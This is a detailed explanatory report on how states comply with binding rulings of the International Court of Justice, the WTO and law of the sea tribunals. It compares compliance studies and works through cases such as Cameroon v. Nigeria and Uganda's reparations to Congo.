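# How states comply with binding rulings of the International Court of Justice, the World Trade Organization and law of the sea tribunals

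## What makes an international ruling binding, and who can enforce it?

International courts and tribunals settle legal disputes between states. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague is the main judicial body of the United Nations and can decide any question of international law that states bring to it. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has its own procedure for complaints that a member has broken a trade agreement. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which covers shipping, fishing, seabed resources and maritime zones, provides for arbitration and for a standing tribunal, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg. Unlike a mediator, who helps the parties resolve a dispute themselves, a court or an arbitrator decides it for them, according to a United Nations handbook on the ICJ.

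Such a decision is a binding ruling, meaning that the losing state has a legal duty to carry it out, whether or not anyone can force it to. None of these courts has police or troops, so a winning state cannot ask an officer to seize the loser's property, as a creditor who wins in a national court usually can. In March 2022 the ICJ ordered Russia to suspend immediately the military operations it had begun in Ukraine three weeks earlier. Philippa Webb recounts in *Patience and Perseverance* that a Kremlin spokesperson rejected the order at once, saying that the Court needs the consent of the parties and that Russia gave none. The Court's authority does depend on consent, but a state may have given it long before the dispute.

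### How a state comes under each system

Every UN member is automatically a party to the ICJ's Statute, the treaty that governs the Court, but the Court can judge a state only if that state has also consented to its jurisdiction. Under Article 36 of the Statute, a state can consent in several ways. It can agree with its opponent to refer a particular dispute to the Court. It can join a treaty with a clause that sends disputes about that treaty to the Court, such as the clause in the Genocide Convention that Ukraine relied on when it sued Russia. Or it can file a general declaration that accepts the Court's jurisdiction in advance, towards any other state that has accepted the same obligation.

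States draft these declarations themselves, and they can limit them or let them lapse. The United Nations list puts expired or terminated declarations in brackets, including those of Bolivia, Brazil, Colombia and El Salvador. Canada has reserved the right to add to or change its exceptions as soon as it notifies the UN Secretary-General, according to the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl. Bulgaria amended its declaration in 2015 to exclude law of the sea disputes, according to the database's page on the Statute, *Statuut van het Internationaal Gerechtshof*. Iran, by contrast, filed a declaration in June 2023. Because governments can exclude in advance the kinds of case they would least like to lose, any count of how often losing states comply covers only the remaining disputes.

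A state that has consented cannot escape a ruling by staying away. If it denies that the Court has jurisdiction, the judges decide whether it does. If it does not appear, the other side may ask for a decision in its favour, but Article 53 requires the judges to first satisfy themselves that they have jurisdiction and that the claim is well founded in fact and law. The judges therefore had to decide whether to accept Russia's view that it had not consented, and at that early stage they found enough of a basis for jurisdiction in the Genocide Convention to issue the order.

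A state consents to the WTO's dispute procedure when it joins, rather than case by case, because members must accept a package of agreements that includes the Dispute Settlement Understanding, the rulebook for complaints. Article 23 of the Understanding requires members to use this procedure, and abide by it, when they seek redress for a breach. A panel hears the complaint first. Either party may then appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, a standing group of seven, three of whom sit on any one case.

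States that join the law of the sea convention also accept judicial settlement, with exceptions. The convention has 172 parties, according to the copy in the Swedish legal database lagen.nu, *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* (1982). Louis Sohn, in *Peaceful Settlement of Disputes in Ocean Conflicts*, traces the arrangement to the negotiators' fear that such a complex text would lack stability and predictability if each party could interpret it alone. Under Part XV, when talks fail, either side can take the dispute to a court or tribunal without the other's further agreement. Each party may declare in advance that it prefers the Hamburg tribunal, the ICJ, or one of two kinds of arbitration. If the two sides have chosen differently, or one has not chosen, the dispute goes to arbitration.

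The compulsory procedures of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea are weakest on some of the subjects that governments guard most closely, and military activity is the clearest example. A coastal state need not accept judicial settlement of disputes about its rights over fish stocks in its exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from the coast, or about certain decisions on foreign marine research there. Article 298 also lets any party opt out, by written declaration, for disputes over sea boundaries, military activities, some law enforcement at sea, and matters that the UN Security Council is handling. A state that has opted out on boundaries may still have to go through conciliation. The parties must then negotiate on the basis of the conciliators' report, but they don't have to reach agreement.

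### Where the duty to obey comes from

Courts issue several kinds of decision, each with a different legal basis. A final judgment ends a case on its merits or on reparation. Provisional measures are urgent orders that protect the parties' rights while the case continues. Prompt release is a fast procedure under the law of the sea convention to free a detained ship and its crew in exchange for a bond. An advisory opinion answers a legal question from an international body.

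| Decision | Legal basis | What the losing state owes |
|---|---|---|
| ICJ final judgment | UN Charter, Article 94(1); ICJ Statute, Articles 59 and 60 | Compliance, without appeal |
| ICJ provisional measures | ICJ Statute, Article 41 | Compliance while the case is pending |
| Law of the sea judgment or award | Convention, Article 296 | Compliance; the decision is final |
| Law of the sea provisional measures | Convention, Article 290(6) | Prompt compliance |
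| Prompt release decision | Convention, Article 292(4) | Prompt release once the bond is posted |
| WTO panel or Appellate Body report | Dispute Settlement Understanding, Articles 16.4, 17.14, 19 and 21 | Removal of the breach, at once or within a reasonable period, after adoption |
| ICJ advisory opinion | UN Charter, Article 96; ICJ Statute, Articles 65 to 68 | Nothing by virtue of the opinion itself |

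The central provision for the ICJ is in Chapter XIV of the United Nations Charter, under which each member "undertakes to comply with the decision" in any case to which it is a party. Under Article 59 of the Court's Statute, a judgment binds only the parties, and only in that case, so it creates no duty for other states, even if they behave in the same way. The losing state cannot appeal, but it can ask the Court to explain what the judgment means. It can also apply for revision if it discovers a decisive fact that it did not know when the judgment was given, provided its ignorance was not due to negligence. It must apply within six months of the discovery and within ten years of the judgment. The Court may require the state to comply before it reopens the case, which makes revision a poor way to delay compliance.

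Provisional measures at the ICJ have a weaker basis in the text. Article 41 lets the Court "indicate" measures that "ought to be taken", and states disputed whether such orders were binding until the Court held that they were in LaGrand (Germany v. United States) in 2001. The law of the sea convention is clearer, stating that the parties "shall comply promptly" with provisional measures. It uses the same words for decisions on the prompt release of detained ships and crews. In those cases the judges decide only on release and the bond, and the detaining state's own courts can still try the shipowner or the crew.

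A WTO panel formally "recommends" that the losing member bring its measure into conformity with the agreement, and its report becomes binding when the Dispute Settlement Body, in which all members sit, adopts it. Adoption is close to automatic because the body must adopt a panel report within 60 days unless a party appeals or every member present, including the winner, agrees to reject it. For an Appellate Body report the period is 30 days, and the parties must accept the report unconditionally.

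A state that loses a WTO dispute can keep the panel report from becoming binding by appealing it. The Dispute Settlement Body cannot consider a report for adoption while an appeal is pending. The Appellate Body needs three members to hear a case, and it fell below that number in December 2019 after the United States had blocked new appointments, so appeals now stay pending indefinitely.

Articles 94 and 59 do not apply to the ICJ's advisory opinions, because these have no parties and therefore no losing state. The UN General Assembly or the Security Council may ask for an opinion on any legal question, and other UN bodies may do so within their field of work if the Assembly authorises them. States can submit written and oral statements without becoming parties. The rules that the judges interpret may already bind states under a treaty or custom, in which case the duty comes from those rules.

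### What a winner can do when the loser refuses

A state that ignores a binding ruling commits a new breach of international law, in addition to the one that lost it the case. How the winning state can respond depends on whether the ruling came from the International Court of Justice, the World Trade Organization or a law of the sea tribunal.

One option is to go back to the court. The ICJ must interpret its judgment at either party's request if they disagree about its meaning. In 1997 the Court held that a 1977 treaty to build locks and dams on the Danube was still valid, and that Hungary and Slovakia had to negotiate in good faith over how to carry it out. When the talks broke down, Slovakia asked the Court in 1998 for an additional judgment rather than just an interpretation. A new case is harder to bring because it needs its own basis in consent, and the loser may have narrowed or ended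 its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in the meantime. If the winner brings a new case and wins again, the loser may ignore that ruling too.

Under Article 94(2) of the Charter, the winning state may also turn to the Security Council, which may "if it deems necessary" make recommendations or decide on measures to give effect to the judgment. A decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no vote against from any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on its peaceful settlement, but on the usual reading that rule does not extend to Article 94. A permanent member can therefore veto measures against an ally or against itself, as the United States did in 1986 after it lost to Nicaragua.

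Article 94(2) covers obligations under a "judgment", while Article 94(1) covers any "decision", so lawyers can argue over whether a state may use Article 94(2) to enforce provisional measures. The Council does receive notice of such measures under the Statute. In *Dialogue with Legal Practitioners*, the ICJ judge Julia Sebutinde writes that the Court and the Council act independently, and that the Council will not step in to enforce a judgment, "much less provisional measures", unless the breach threatens international peace and security. She is describing how the Council behaves, since the text of Article 94 sets no such threshold. She also calls compliance voluntary and enforcement political. Because she insists in the same piece that provisional measures create legal obligations, "voluntary" must mean that nobody forces the state to comply, not that it is free to ignore the ruling.

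Part XV of the law of the sea convention has no counterpart to Article 94(2) of the UN Charter. A state that wins a law of the sea case at the ICJ can still go to the Security Council under Article 94(2), because it holds an ICJ judgment. A state that wins before arbitrators or the Hamburg tribunal depends on further proceedings and diplomacy.

The WTO has the most developed compliance procedure, with a set timetable. Within 30 days of a ruling's adoption, the losing member must tell the Dispute Settlement Body how it intends to implement the ruling. If it cannot comply immediately, it gets a reasonable period to do so. An arbitrator sets this period if the parties cannot agree, with a guideline of at most 15 months. Six months after the period is set, the case goes on the body's agenda and stays there, with written progress reports, until the members consider the issue resolved. If the losing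 member claims to have complied and the winning member disagrees, a panel (the original one where possible) rules on the new measure, normally within 90 days.

When the period runs out without compliance, the winner can ask for talks on compensation, but the loser does not have to agree to any. After 20 days without a deal, the winner may request permission to suspend trade concessions towards the loser, usually by raising tariffs on its goods. The Dispute Settlement Body authorises this retaliation unless all members agree to refuse. The loser can send the proposed amount to arbitration. The winner should first retaliate in the sector where the breach occurred, and may move to other sectors, or to a different agreement, only if staying in that sector would be impracticable or ineffective.

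The retaliation must be equivalent to the harm that the breach does to the winner, so it cannot serve as a punishment, and it must stop once the loser removes the offending measure or the parties settle. Its effect also depends on the size of the winner's market, since a small economy that raises tariffs on goods from a very large one may hurt its own consumers more than it hurts the loser's exporters. But no WTO member can protect itself with a veto, as a permanent member of the Security Council can.

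Other states can also apply pressure through public criticism, sanctions or withholding cooperation. A judgment binds only the parties, so it does not by itself oblige other states to help the winner, and they act when it suits them. Webb quotes the legal scholar Heather Jones, who argues that international attention makes defying the Court more damaging to a state's reputation. Webb also reports that, after Russia's refusal to comply in 2022, a Ukrainian foreign ministry spokesperson said Russia would one day want to rejoin the family of civilised nations and would have to comply fully with the rulings to do so.

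### Compliance, implementation and settlement

A state complies with a ruling when its conduct matches what the ruling requires, whatever its reasons. Implementation means the steps that bring this about, such as a new law, a troop withdrawal or a payment. Webb uses a somewhat stricter test of compliance, taken from the legal scholar Colter Paulson, which also requires the state to accept the judgment as final and perform its obligations reasonably and in good faith. A government that denounces a judgment but does exactly what it requires meets the first definition but arguably fails Paulson's test.

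Neither test depends on whether the dispute is over. In March 2018 Nicaragua paid Costa Rica the $378,890.59 that the ICJ had awarded for environmental damage in their border area, and by paying it both implemented the judgment and complied with it. The Danube judgment required the two governments to negotiate in good faith, which they can do for years without agreeing on a dam. Slovakia dropped its request for an additional judgment in 2017, and when Webb wrote, the talks still appeared to be going on slowly. The dispute was unsettled twenty years after the judgment, but that does not by itself prove that either state had disobeyed the Court.

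## How often do states comply with final judgments of the ICJ?

States carry out most final judgments of the ICJ at least in part, though often late. Researchers who have followed up the cases agree on this but disagree on how often the losing state does everything the judgment requires. Abdulqawi Yusuf, then the Court's president, told the Royal Academy of Belgium in 2018 that compliance was "not only satisfactory, but nearly total", apart from some delays. Webb, who quotes him, reviewed 20 final judgments from roughly the past ten years and found full compliance with five, partial compliance with four and no compliance with another four. Five more imposed no obligation. States therefore complied fully with 38% of the 13 judgments that she classified and that required something, and at least partly with 69%.

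Both assessments are defensible. To calculate a compliance rate, researchers have to decide which judgments to count, how much the losing state must do to comply and how long to give it. Any of these decisions can change the rate by ten percentage points or more.

### The main studies

A state's conduct after a judgment is harder to trace than the case itself. Paulson (2004), in *Compliance With Final Judgments of the International Court of Justice Since 1987*, quotes the ICJ judge Robert Jennings, who found it ironic that the Court publishes so much detail about its business up to the judgment, yet it is so hard to find out what happened afterwards. Paulson relied almost entirely on public sources such as news reports and letters to the UN. Constanze Schulte published a book the same year on the whole period since 1946. Llamzon (2007), in *Jurisdiction and Compliance in Recent Decisions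 of the International Court of Justice*, drew on both and re-examined the five most troublesome judgments. Jones, in *Why Comply?* (2012), extended the review to the end of 2010. Mitchell and Hensel (2007), in *Compliance with ICJ/PCIJ Decisions on Territorial, River, and Maritime Issues*, covered fewer subjects but went back to 1923 to include the ICJ's predecessor, the Permanent Court of International Justice.

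| Author | Judgments covered | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schulte | 27 cases, 1946 to 2003 | Proper execution, whatever the motive | "Generally satisfactory"; several open refusals, the last in 1986 |
| Paulson | 14 cases, 1989 to 2004 | Acceptance as final, and reasonable performance in good faith | No direct defiance; less compliance in five cases |
| Llamzon | Five problem cases after 1986 | Later conduct in line with the judgment, whatever the state says | Substantial but imperfect compliance in almost all |
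| Jones | Judgments on the merits, 1986 to 2010 | Only complete and lasting rejection is a failure | No outright defiance |
| Mitchell and Hensel | 29 awards, 1923 to 2007 | Both sides accept and implement the terms | 25 yes, 3 yes after a further application, 1 no |
| Webb | 20 judgments over about ten years | Paulson's test | 5 full, 4 partial, 4 none, 5 without an obligation |

### Which judgments to count

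The worst cases of non-compliance are old, so the measured compliance rate depends on the starting date. Llamzon, drawing on Schulte, lists six disputes in which a state openly refused to obey, at least for a time. Albania would not pay for mine damage to British warships in the Corfu Channel, Iceland kept enforcing a disputed fishing limit, and the United States rejected the Nicaragua judgment of 1986. Iran refused twice, over a nationalised British oil company and over the American hostages in Tehran, and France refused once, over its nuclear tests in the Pacific.

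In two of the six cases, Iran and France respectively disobeyed provisional measures, not a final judgment. States generally have a poorer record of complying with such measures. The ICJ ruled in 1952 that it had no jurisdiction over the oil dispute. In 1974 it ruled that Australia's and New Zealand's claims against France no longer had an object, because France had announced the end of the tests.

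Schulte found no sufficient evidence of non-compliance after the Nicaragua judgment, and the studies by Paulson, Llamzon and Jones all begin after it. Their finding that no state openly defied the Court therefore covers only about 1987 to 2010 and leaves out Nicaragua, the case that prompted much of the debate. The finding is also out of date, because Kenya refused to take part in Somalia's case over their sea boundary and then rejected the 2021 judgment.

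Mitchell and Hensel's rate of 97% (28 of 29) is partly a result of which disputes they include. They count only disputes over territory, rivers and sea areas, which excludes the Tehran and Nicaragua cases, and they leave out the Corfu Channel case because it concerned compensation. Six of their 29 awards come from the Permanent Court, and three of those six (over Jaworzina, the monastery of Saint-Naoum, and Mosul) were formally advisory opinions to the Council of the League of Nations. Without these three the rate is almost the same, at 25 of 26. In all nine cases where neither state was a democracy, both sides eventually complied, although two of the cases went back to the Court first. The numbers are too small to compare kinds of government, but they do not suggest that only democracies carry out judgments.

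Shigeru Oda, an ICJ judge for over 25 years, was more sceptical and doubted that a judgment would do much good if one side had never wanted it. In a 2000 article, which Llamzon summarises, he set aside the cases that both states had agreed to bring and looked at the 28 in which the respondent objected to the Court's jurisdiction. The Court dismissed 13 for lack of jurisdiction and the applicants withdrew two, leaving 13 judgments. Oda thought that four of these had lost their object almost at once and that seven had achieved "a meaningful result". In the other two, the Tehran and Nicaragua cases, the losing state did not comply with the judgment as such.

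Oda's seven judgments are 54% of the 13, and 78% of the nine that still had an object. Neither figure is quite a compliance rate, because the seven include Barcelona Traction, in which the Court rejected Belgium's claim and Spain had nothing to carry out, and Corfu Channel, in which Albania held out for more than 40 years.

Other sceptics measure how much states use the Court. The law professor Eric Posner has argued that it is in long-term decline. By his figures, which Llamzon reports, 60% of states accepted its compulsory jurisdiction in 1950 and 34% did by the mid-2000s. Compliance can still be high, since governments that keep their hardest disputes away from the Court have fewer unwelcome judgments to disobey. The Court had also not come to depend on cases that both sides wanted. Llamzon, using case lists by Posner and by Tom Ginsburg and Richard McAdams, counts 105 cases filed up to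 December 2004. The two states submitted only 19 of them jointly, and in 75 the applicant relied on consent that the other side had given in advance.

The denominator in Webb's count is unclear. Her categories add up to 18 judgments instead of 20, and she names only 17 in her footnotes. She does not identify the fourth case of non-compliance or the two judgments that she leaves outside every category. Some of her classifications are also debatable. For example, she lists *Certain Iranian Assets*, in which the Court told the United States to compensate Iran, under no compliance because no talks on the amount had been reported by October 2023, about seven months after the judgment. The table below shows the effect of changing one counting decision at a time.

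| Change to Webb's count | Full compliance | Full or partial compliance |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 of 13 (38%) | 9 of 13 (69%) |
| States complied fully with both unclassified judgments | 7 of 15 (47%) | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| States complied with neither unclassified judgment | 5 of 15 (33%) | 9 of 15 (60%) |
| *Certain Iranian Assets* is too recent to count | 5 of 12 (42%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| Japan complied fully with the Whaling judgment | 6 of 13 (46%) | 10 of 13 (77%) |
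| Judgments without an obligation count as full compliance | 10 of 18 (56%) | 14 of 18 (78%) |

If states complied fully with both unclassified judgments and with the Whaling judgment, and *Certain Iranian Assets* is excluded as too recent, the rate of full or partial compliance reaches 12 of 14, or 86%, and the rate of full compliance 57%. That is a good record, but some way from "nearly total". In fairness to Yusuf, seven of the 12 judgments that Webb names as requiring something came after his speech. States had complied fully with three of the earlier five and partly with a fourth.

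### How much the losing state has to do

Jones uses the most lenient standard. She counts a state as directly non-compliant only if it rejects the judgment completely and never gives way. A government that publicly accepts a judgment and then does nothing is guilty of only "slight" non-compliance, and one that makes real efforts but cannot carry out the judgment is not counted as non-compliant at all. A study using this definition is almost certain to find no direct non-compliance, and that finding is weak evidence of how many winning states got what the Court awarded them.

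Paulson's definition of compliance is stricter, since it also requires the state to perform its obligations reasonably and in good faith. But he assumed compliance wherever he found little information and no public complaint. That is reasonable for a boundary that both sides care about, because the winner would probably protest if the loser did not comply. It is riskier where the winner is weak or has other business with the loser and prefers to keep quiet. Two of the 14 judgments he studied imposed no duty on anyone, and Schulte left both out for that reason. Without them, states complied without notable trouble in seven of 12 cases (58%) instead of nine of 14 (64%).

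Different tests of compliance can give opposite results for the same case. In two 1974 judgments, the ICJ held that Iceland could not unilaterally exclude British and West German boats from waters up to 50 miles from its coast. Iceland, which had not taken part in the proceedings, ignored the judgments. Llamzon therefore lists its response among the open refusals. Mitchell and Hensel record compliance in both cases because they mostly look at whether the claim ended, and here it did, largely on Iceland's terms. Oda put the two judgments among those that had lost their object, because the law of the sea was changing and states soon came to accept much wider coastal zones.

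Mitchell and Hensel also record compliance in three frontier disputes that Paulson counts among his five problem cases: El Salvador and Honduras, Libya and Chad, and Cameroon and Nigeria. They disagree partly because Paulson was writing in 2004, two years before Nigeria agreed to withdraw from the Bakassi Peninsula and before El Salvador and Honduras finished marking their border. Still, if all three frontier disputes and the two Icelandic cases counted as failures, Mitchell and Hensel's compliance rate would drop from 97% to 79%.

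Webb's middle category, partial compliance, avoids some of these all-or-nothing choices, but it covers very different behaviour. In 2019 the Court required Pakistan to give India consular access to Kulbhushan Jadhav, an Indian whom Pakistan had sentenced to death, and to review his conviction. Pakistan granted access and passed a law on appeals, which India considers inadequate. In 2022 the Court told Colombia to stop interfering with Nicaraguan vessels in Nicaragua's waters. Colombian representatives replied that the judges had never ordered their navy to leave. Webb counts this as partial compliance, but elsewhere in the same chapter she calls it "apparent non-compliance" caused by the judgment's vagueness. She also puts a 2023 judgment that rejected Nicaragua's claims against Colombia in the partial group, although it is hard to see what Colombia still had to do.

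Her evidence for full compliance is uneven too. Nicaragua's payment to Costa Rica is well documented, but two of the five entries come from that one dispute. For the 2022 judgment on the Silala, a river that flows from Bolivia into Chile, she relies on statements by both governments accepting the result. For the 2013 judgment on the land around the Preah Vihear temple, her source for Thailand and Cambodia's acceptance is a news article from June 2011, which predates the judgment. Some of the "full" grades therefore rest on what governments said or on the absence of reported problems, though this doesn't show that the states disobeyed.

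The Whaling judgment is probably the hardest to grade. Japan hunted whales in the Antarctic under a research programme called JARPA II, relying on a treaty exception for science. Australia sued, and in 2014 the Court found that the programme did not qualify. It ordered Japan to revoke the programme's permits and grant no more of them. Japan ended JARPA II, but it returned to the Antarctic in the 2015–16 season with a new research programme, and in 2017 it proposed another for the western North Pacific. Webb counts this as no compliance.

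Read literally, the order covered one named programme, and Japan closed it. The counterargument is that a state must carry out a judgment in good faith, which rules out restarting the same activity under a new name. Paulson thinks the operative part of a judgment binds the parties as the rest of the opinion explains it, and the Court had said it expected Japan to take account of its reasoning before issuing new permits. The grade therefore depends on whether the new programme was better science than the old one, and the Court never ruled on that. Since Japan did carry out the explicit order, "partial" seems easier to defend than "none". In 2019 Japan left the International Whaling Commission, stopped hunting in the Antarctic and turned to commercial whaling in its own waters. Its conduct in the Antarctic now matches even a broad reading of the judgment, though the judgment probably had little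 to do with that.

### How long to wait

Compliance usually improves with time. In 1987 the legal scholar Jonathan Charney reported four cases of non-compliance with final judgments, and three other judgments were still too recent to assess. Paulson found that states appeared to have carried out all three by 2004. The oldest of the four cases, Corfu Channel, was settled by Albania and Britain in 1992 and concluded in 1996, 47 years after the judgment. In 2011 Greece lost a case over its objection to NATO membership for the country now called North Macedonia. Webb treats Greece's ratification of that membership in February 2019 as compliance. By then the country had agreed to change its name, as Greece wanted.

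A state can also stop complying with a judgment. In 2012 the Court held that Italian courts had violated Germany's immunity by hearing claims over Nazi war crimes, and the Italian parliament passed a law to block such suits. In 2014 Italy's Constitutional Court declared the ICJ's ruling incompatible with the right to a judicial remedy. The claims resumed, and in 2022 Germany sued Italy again. A researcher who assessed the case in 2013 would have had good reason to record compliance, but would have needed to change that assessment a year later.

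Mitchell and Hensel avoid this problem by counting a judgment as a failure if states have not carried it out after five years. The Danube dams dispute between Hungary and Slovakia is the only case they count as a failure for this reason. Hungary had abandoned the joint project in 1989, fearing for Budapest's water supply, and Slovakia began damming the river on its own in 1992. The 1997 judgment found both states at fault.

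The judgment required the two states to negotiate in good faith, so their slow talks are not necessarily a breach. The states would also pass Jones's test if the delay came from real difficulty. The only failure in Mitchell and Hensel's count, the most favourable one, is therefore doubtful, and treating it as compliance would raise their rate to 100%.

Webb would replace the fixed deadline with a test from human rights law, which asks whether the delay was undue. Human rights bodies look at how complex the case is, how the parties and the authorities behaved and how much harm the delay did. This test suits the variety of ICJ judgments better than a five-year limit, because moving a border takes longer than paying compensation. But two researchers could apply it to the same case and disagree, which is the problem the deadline was meant to solve.

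Even compensation can take a long time to settle. The Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Uganda in 1999 over its part in the war there. In 2005 the Court found that Uganda had unlawfully occupied part of the east of the country and supported armed groups, and it left the two states to agree on reparation. They could not, and Congo went back to the Court in 2015. In February 2022 the Court awarded Congo US$325 million. UN News (2022) reports that $225 million of this was for harm to people, $40 million for property and $60 million for natural resources. Congo had asked for more than $11 billion. The Court ordered Uganda to pay in five instalments of $65 million, due each 1 September from 2022 to 2026.

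Uganda's foreign ministry called the judgment "unfair and wrong" and rejected any finding of wrongdoing by its army, according to TRT World's *Uganda calls ICJ ruling awarding DR Congo reparations 'unfair and wrong'*. Uganda nonetheless paid the first instalment, which its finance ministry confirmed in September 2022, according to Africanews' *Uganda pays DRC 65m in first installment of war reparations* (2022). Webb classified the judgment as fully complied with based on that payment alone, although four more were still to come. By June 2026 Uganda had made four payments totalling $260 million, according to the Rwandan outlet KT Press' *Congo’s $260 Million Uganda Reparations Vanish Into Corruption* (2026). The fifth and last fell due on 1 September 2026. Eight days later Congo's justice ministry announced a first phase of collective reparations worth $120 million, according to allAfrica's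 *Une première phase de réparations de 120 millions USD lancée* (2026). There is no public confirmation yet that Uganda has paid the last instalment.

Uganda's payment record since the 2022 judgment has been nearly exemplary. However, it made its first payment 17 years after the Court ruled in 2005 that it owed reparation, although the Court allowed much of that time by leaving the amount to negotiation.

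Uganda owes the money to the Congolese state, so its compliance does not depend on whether the victims receive anything. Many victims have received nothing. In September 2026, Congo's highest court of appeal sentenced a former justice minister, Constant Mutamba, to ten years in prison for embezzling from the fund meant to compensate them, according to allAfrica's *Constant Mutamba condamné à 10 ans de prison pour détournement*.

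## How are ICJ boundary judgments carried out on the ground?

In a boundary judgment, the ICJ delimits the border by deciding where the line runs, mostly from old treaties and maps. The two states then have to demarcate it by putting up pillars along the line. Soldiers, police and officials on the wrong side have to leave, and the people who live there may come under a foreign government. Cameroon v. Nigeria, which the Court decided on 10 October 2002, involved all of these steps, and almost 24 years later the two governments still haven't finished carrying out the judgment.

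### Cameroon v. Nigeria

Cameroon and Nigeria share a border of about 2,100 kilometres between Lake Chad and the Gulf of Guinea, according to allAfrica. Cameroon sued in March 1994, after their troops clashed on the Bakassi Peninsula, an area of mangroves and fishing villages close to offshore oil. Both states had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance, Cameroon only weeks before it sued. Nigeria objected that this took it by surprise, but the Court rejected its objections in 1998.

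The Court gave Cameroon the Bakassi peninsula, which a 1913 agreement between Britain and Germany had put on the Cameroonian side, along with disputed land near Lake Chad. In Webb's summary, Nigeria won the maritime part of the case and much of the land boundary between those two areas. The Court told Nigeria to withdraw its administration and forces from Cameroonian territory "expeditiously and without condition", and told Cameroon to do the same wherever its officials were on Nigerian land. It set no deadline for the withdrawals and appointed nobody to verify them.

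A month before the judgment, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan met Presidents Paul Biya of Cameroon and Olusegun Obasanjo of Nigeria, and the UN announced that both would abide by the ruling. Nigeria disputed the announcement, and after the judgment its government refused to accept the loss of Bakassi. Most of the residents were Nigerians, and Nigeria's constitution listed Bakassi as one of the country's local government areas.

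Annan brought the presidents together again in Geneva on 15 November 2002, and at their request the UN set up a joint body, the Cameroon-Nigeria Mixed Commission, to carry out the judgment. Annan's envoy for West Africa chaired its July 2005 meeting in Yaoundé, where a Cameroonian vice-prime minister led Cameroon's delegation and Bola Ajibola led Nigeria's (Cameroon-Nigeria Mixed Commission, 2005). Ajibola had been the judge Nigeria appointed to the case, and he had dissented. Nigeria handed over villages near Lake Chad in December 2003 but missed a September 2004 deadline for Bakassi.

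On 12 June 2006 Presidents Biya of Cameroon and Obasanjo of Nigeria signed an agreement at Greentree, an estate near New York. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan signed as a witness, as did France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Nigeria recognised Cameroon's sovereignty over the Bakassi peninsula in the first article. The rest set a timetable for the handover, which both states kept.

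| Stage | Limit in the Greentree Agreement | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nigerian troops leave Bakassi | 60 days after signing, plus 30 more at most | Ceremony on 14 August 2006, day 63 |
| Nigerian officials and police leave the part they still run | Two years after the troops | Handover on 14 August 2008 |
| Special regime for residents ends | Five years after that | August 2013 |

During the last five years, Cameroon had to let Nigerian officials visit the Nigerians in that part of the peninsula, and it could not apply its customs and immigration laws to residents returning directly from Nigeria. Cameroon also promised, with no end date, not to force Nigerians in Bakassi to leave or change their nationality, to protect their property and customary land rights, and to let them keep farming and fishing.

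### What each part of the machinery did

The Mixed Commission was chaired by someone from neither government. He could not overrule a delegation, but he could travel between the capitals when talks stalled. The UN envoy who now holds the post did so in March 2026, when he visited Yaoundé and Abuja to urge both governments to approve a survey report, according to the UN Secretary-General's *SG Report on the activities of UNOWAS June 2026* (2026), which covers the UN office for West Africa and the Sahel. A minister can probably defend a concession more easily at home if the proposal came from the UN rather than the rival government.

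UN observers followed the withdrawals, so neither army had to take the other's word. The Greentree Agreement also created a committee of the two states, the UN and the four witness governments to monitor it and deal with disputes over its meaning. Surveyors work under similar checks. UNOWAS's *CNMC Demarcation Process Continues Despite Security Concerns* describes four mapping specialists in the field alongside the contractor and experts from both countries. Together they had built 136 pillars in just over a month.

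The Court had required Nigeria only to leave "expeditiously", so Nigeria could say that it was still preparing to go. After June 2006, Cameroon and four governments whose goodwill mattered to Nigeria could cite the staged deadlines.

The guarantees for residents removed Nigeria's best public reason for staying, which was that it was protecting its own citizens. They worked less well for the residents, many of whom moved to Nigeria. Part of the reason is that Cameroon, Nigeria, the European Union and the United Kingdom paid into a UN trust fund for the demarcation, while help for the people affected has depended on separate appeals. By 2013 the commission had already asked donors to fund food, water, school and resettlement projects, according to UN News' *UN-backed panel on Cameroon-Nigeria border demarcation concludes latest session* (2013). It was still asking for support in 2024, when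 Cameroon had only just finished assessing what people in its three northern border regions needed, according to UNOWAS's *Communiqué adopted at the sixth Extraordinary Meeting of the Cameroon-Nigeria Mixed Commission* (2024).

### The unfinished border

Deadlines have worked far worse for placing the pillars than for withdrawing the troops. By April 2013 experts from both countries had agreed on 95% of the pillar placements, UN News reported. In 2015 Biya and the new Nigerian president, Muhammadu Buhari, endorsed a plan to finish by the end of that year, according to The News Nigeria (2015). The commission later aimed for the end of 2025. The current target is the end of 2027, according to UNOWAS's *Cameroon and Nigeria join forces to finalize their common border*.

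The last few per cent have taken so long partly because the two governments read the judgment differently in three places. PRNigeria (2022) names them as Rhoumski, Pillar 8 and Koja, and reports that the commission planned to ask the Court to clarify the judgment. In June 2024 the commission dropped that plan and told its technical experts to resolve the three areas "in a pragmatic way". Two states may lawfully agree on a line that differs a little from the one in a judgment. This was probably quicker than another case, but it left nobody to settle any disagreement between the two governments.

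They reached an agreement in Geneva in 2025, and a joint team checked its coordinates in the field between 28 November and 10 December. The commission's demarcation experts adopted the findings in February 2026. By the end of June the two heads of delegation had not yet approved them, according to the UN Secretary-General. The surveyors can build the last pillars, draw the final maps and write the boundary statement only after that approval. The two governments have also not yet agreed on a framework for sharing oil and gas that lies across the maritime boundary, although the commission had recommended one by 2022.

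Neither Nigeria nor Cameroon seems to be reopening the question of who owns Bakassi. In June 2026 their defence ministers signed a pact on intelligence sharing, joint training and security along the southern border (Aleke, 2026, *Nigeria, Cameroon Deepen Defence Ties to Secure Shared Southern Border*). Days earlier, armed Cameroonian soldiers had allegedly entered Danare, a Nigerian community in Cross River State (Cameroon Concord News, *Cameroon, Nigeria sign border security pact*). In the years before 2002, troops from the two countries fought over such incidents.

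### Libya and Chad, El Salvador and Honduras, Peru and Chile

Libya had occupied the Aouzou Strip, a band of desert in northern Chad, since 1973, and the two countries had fought a war there. In 1989 they agreed to go to the Court if they could not settle the dispute within about a year. On 3 February 1994 the judges ruled that the whole strip belonged to Chad under a 1955 treaty between Libya and France. Webb writes that Libya first rejected the judgment and reportedly reinforced its troops. But in April the two governments agreed on a schedule for withdrawal, and the Security Council sent a small group of observers to monitor it. The last Libyan troops left by 30 May 1994, less than four months after the judgment.

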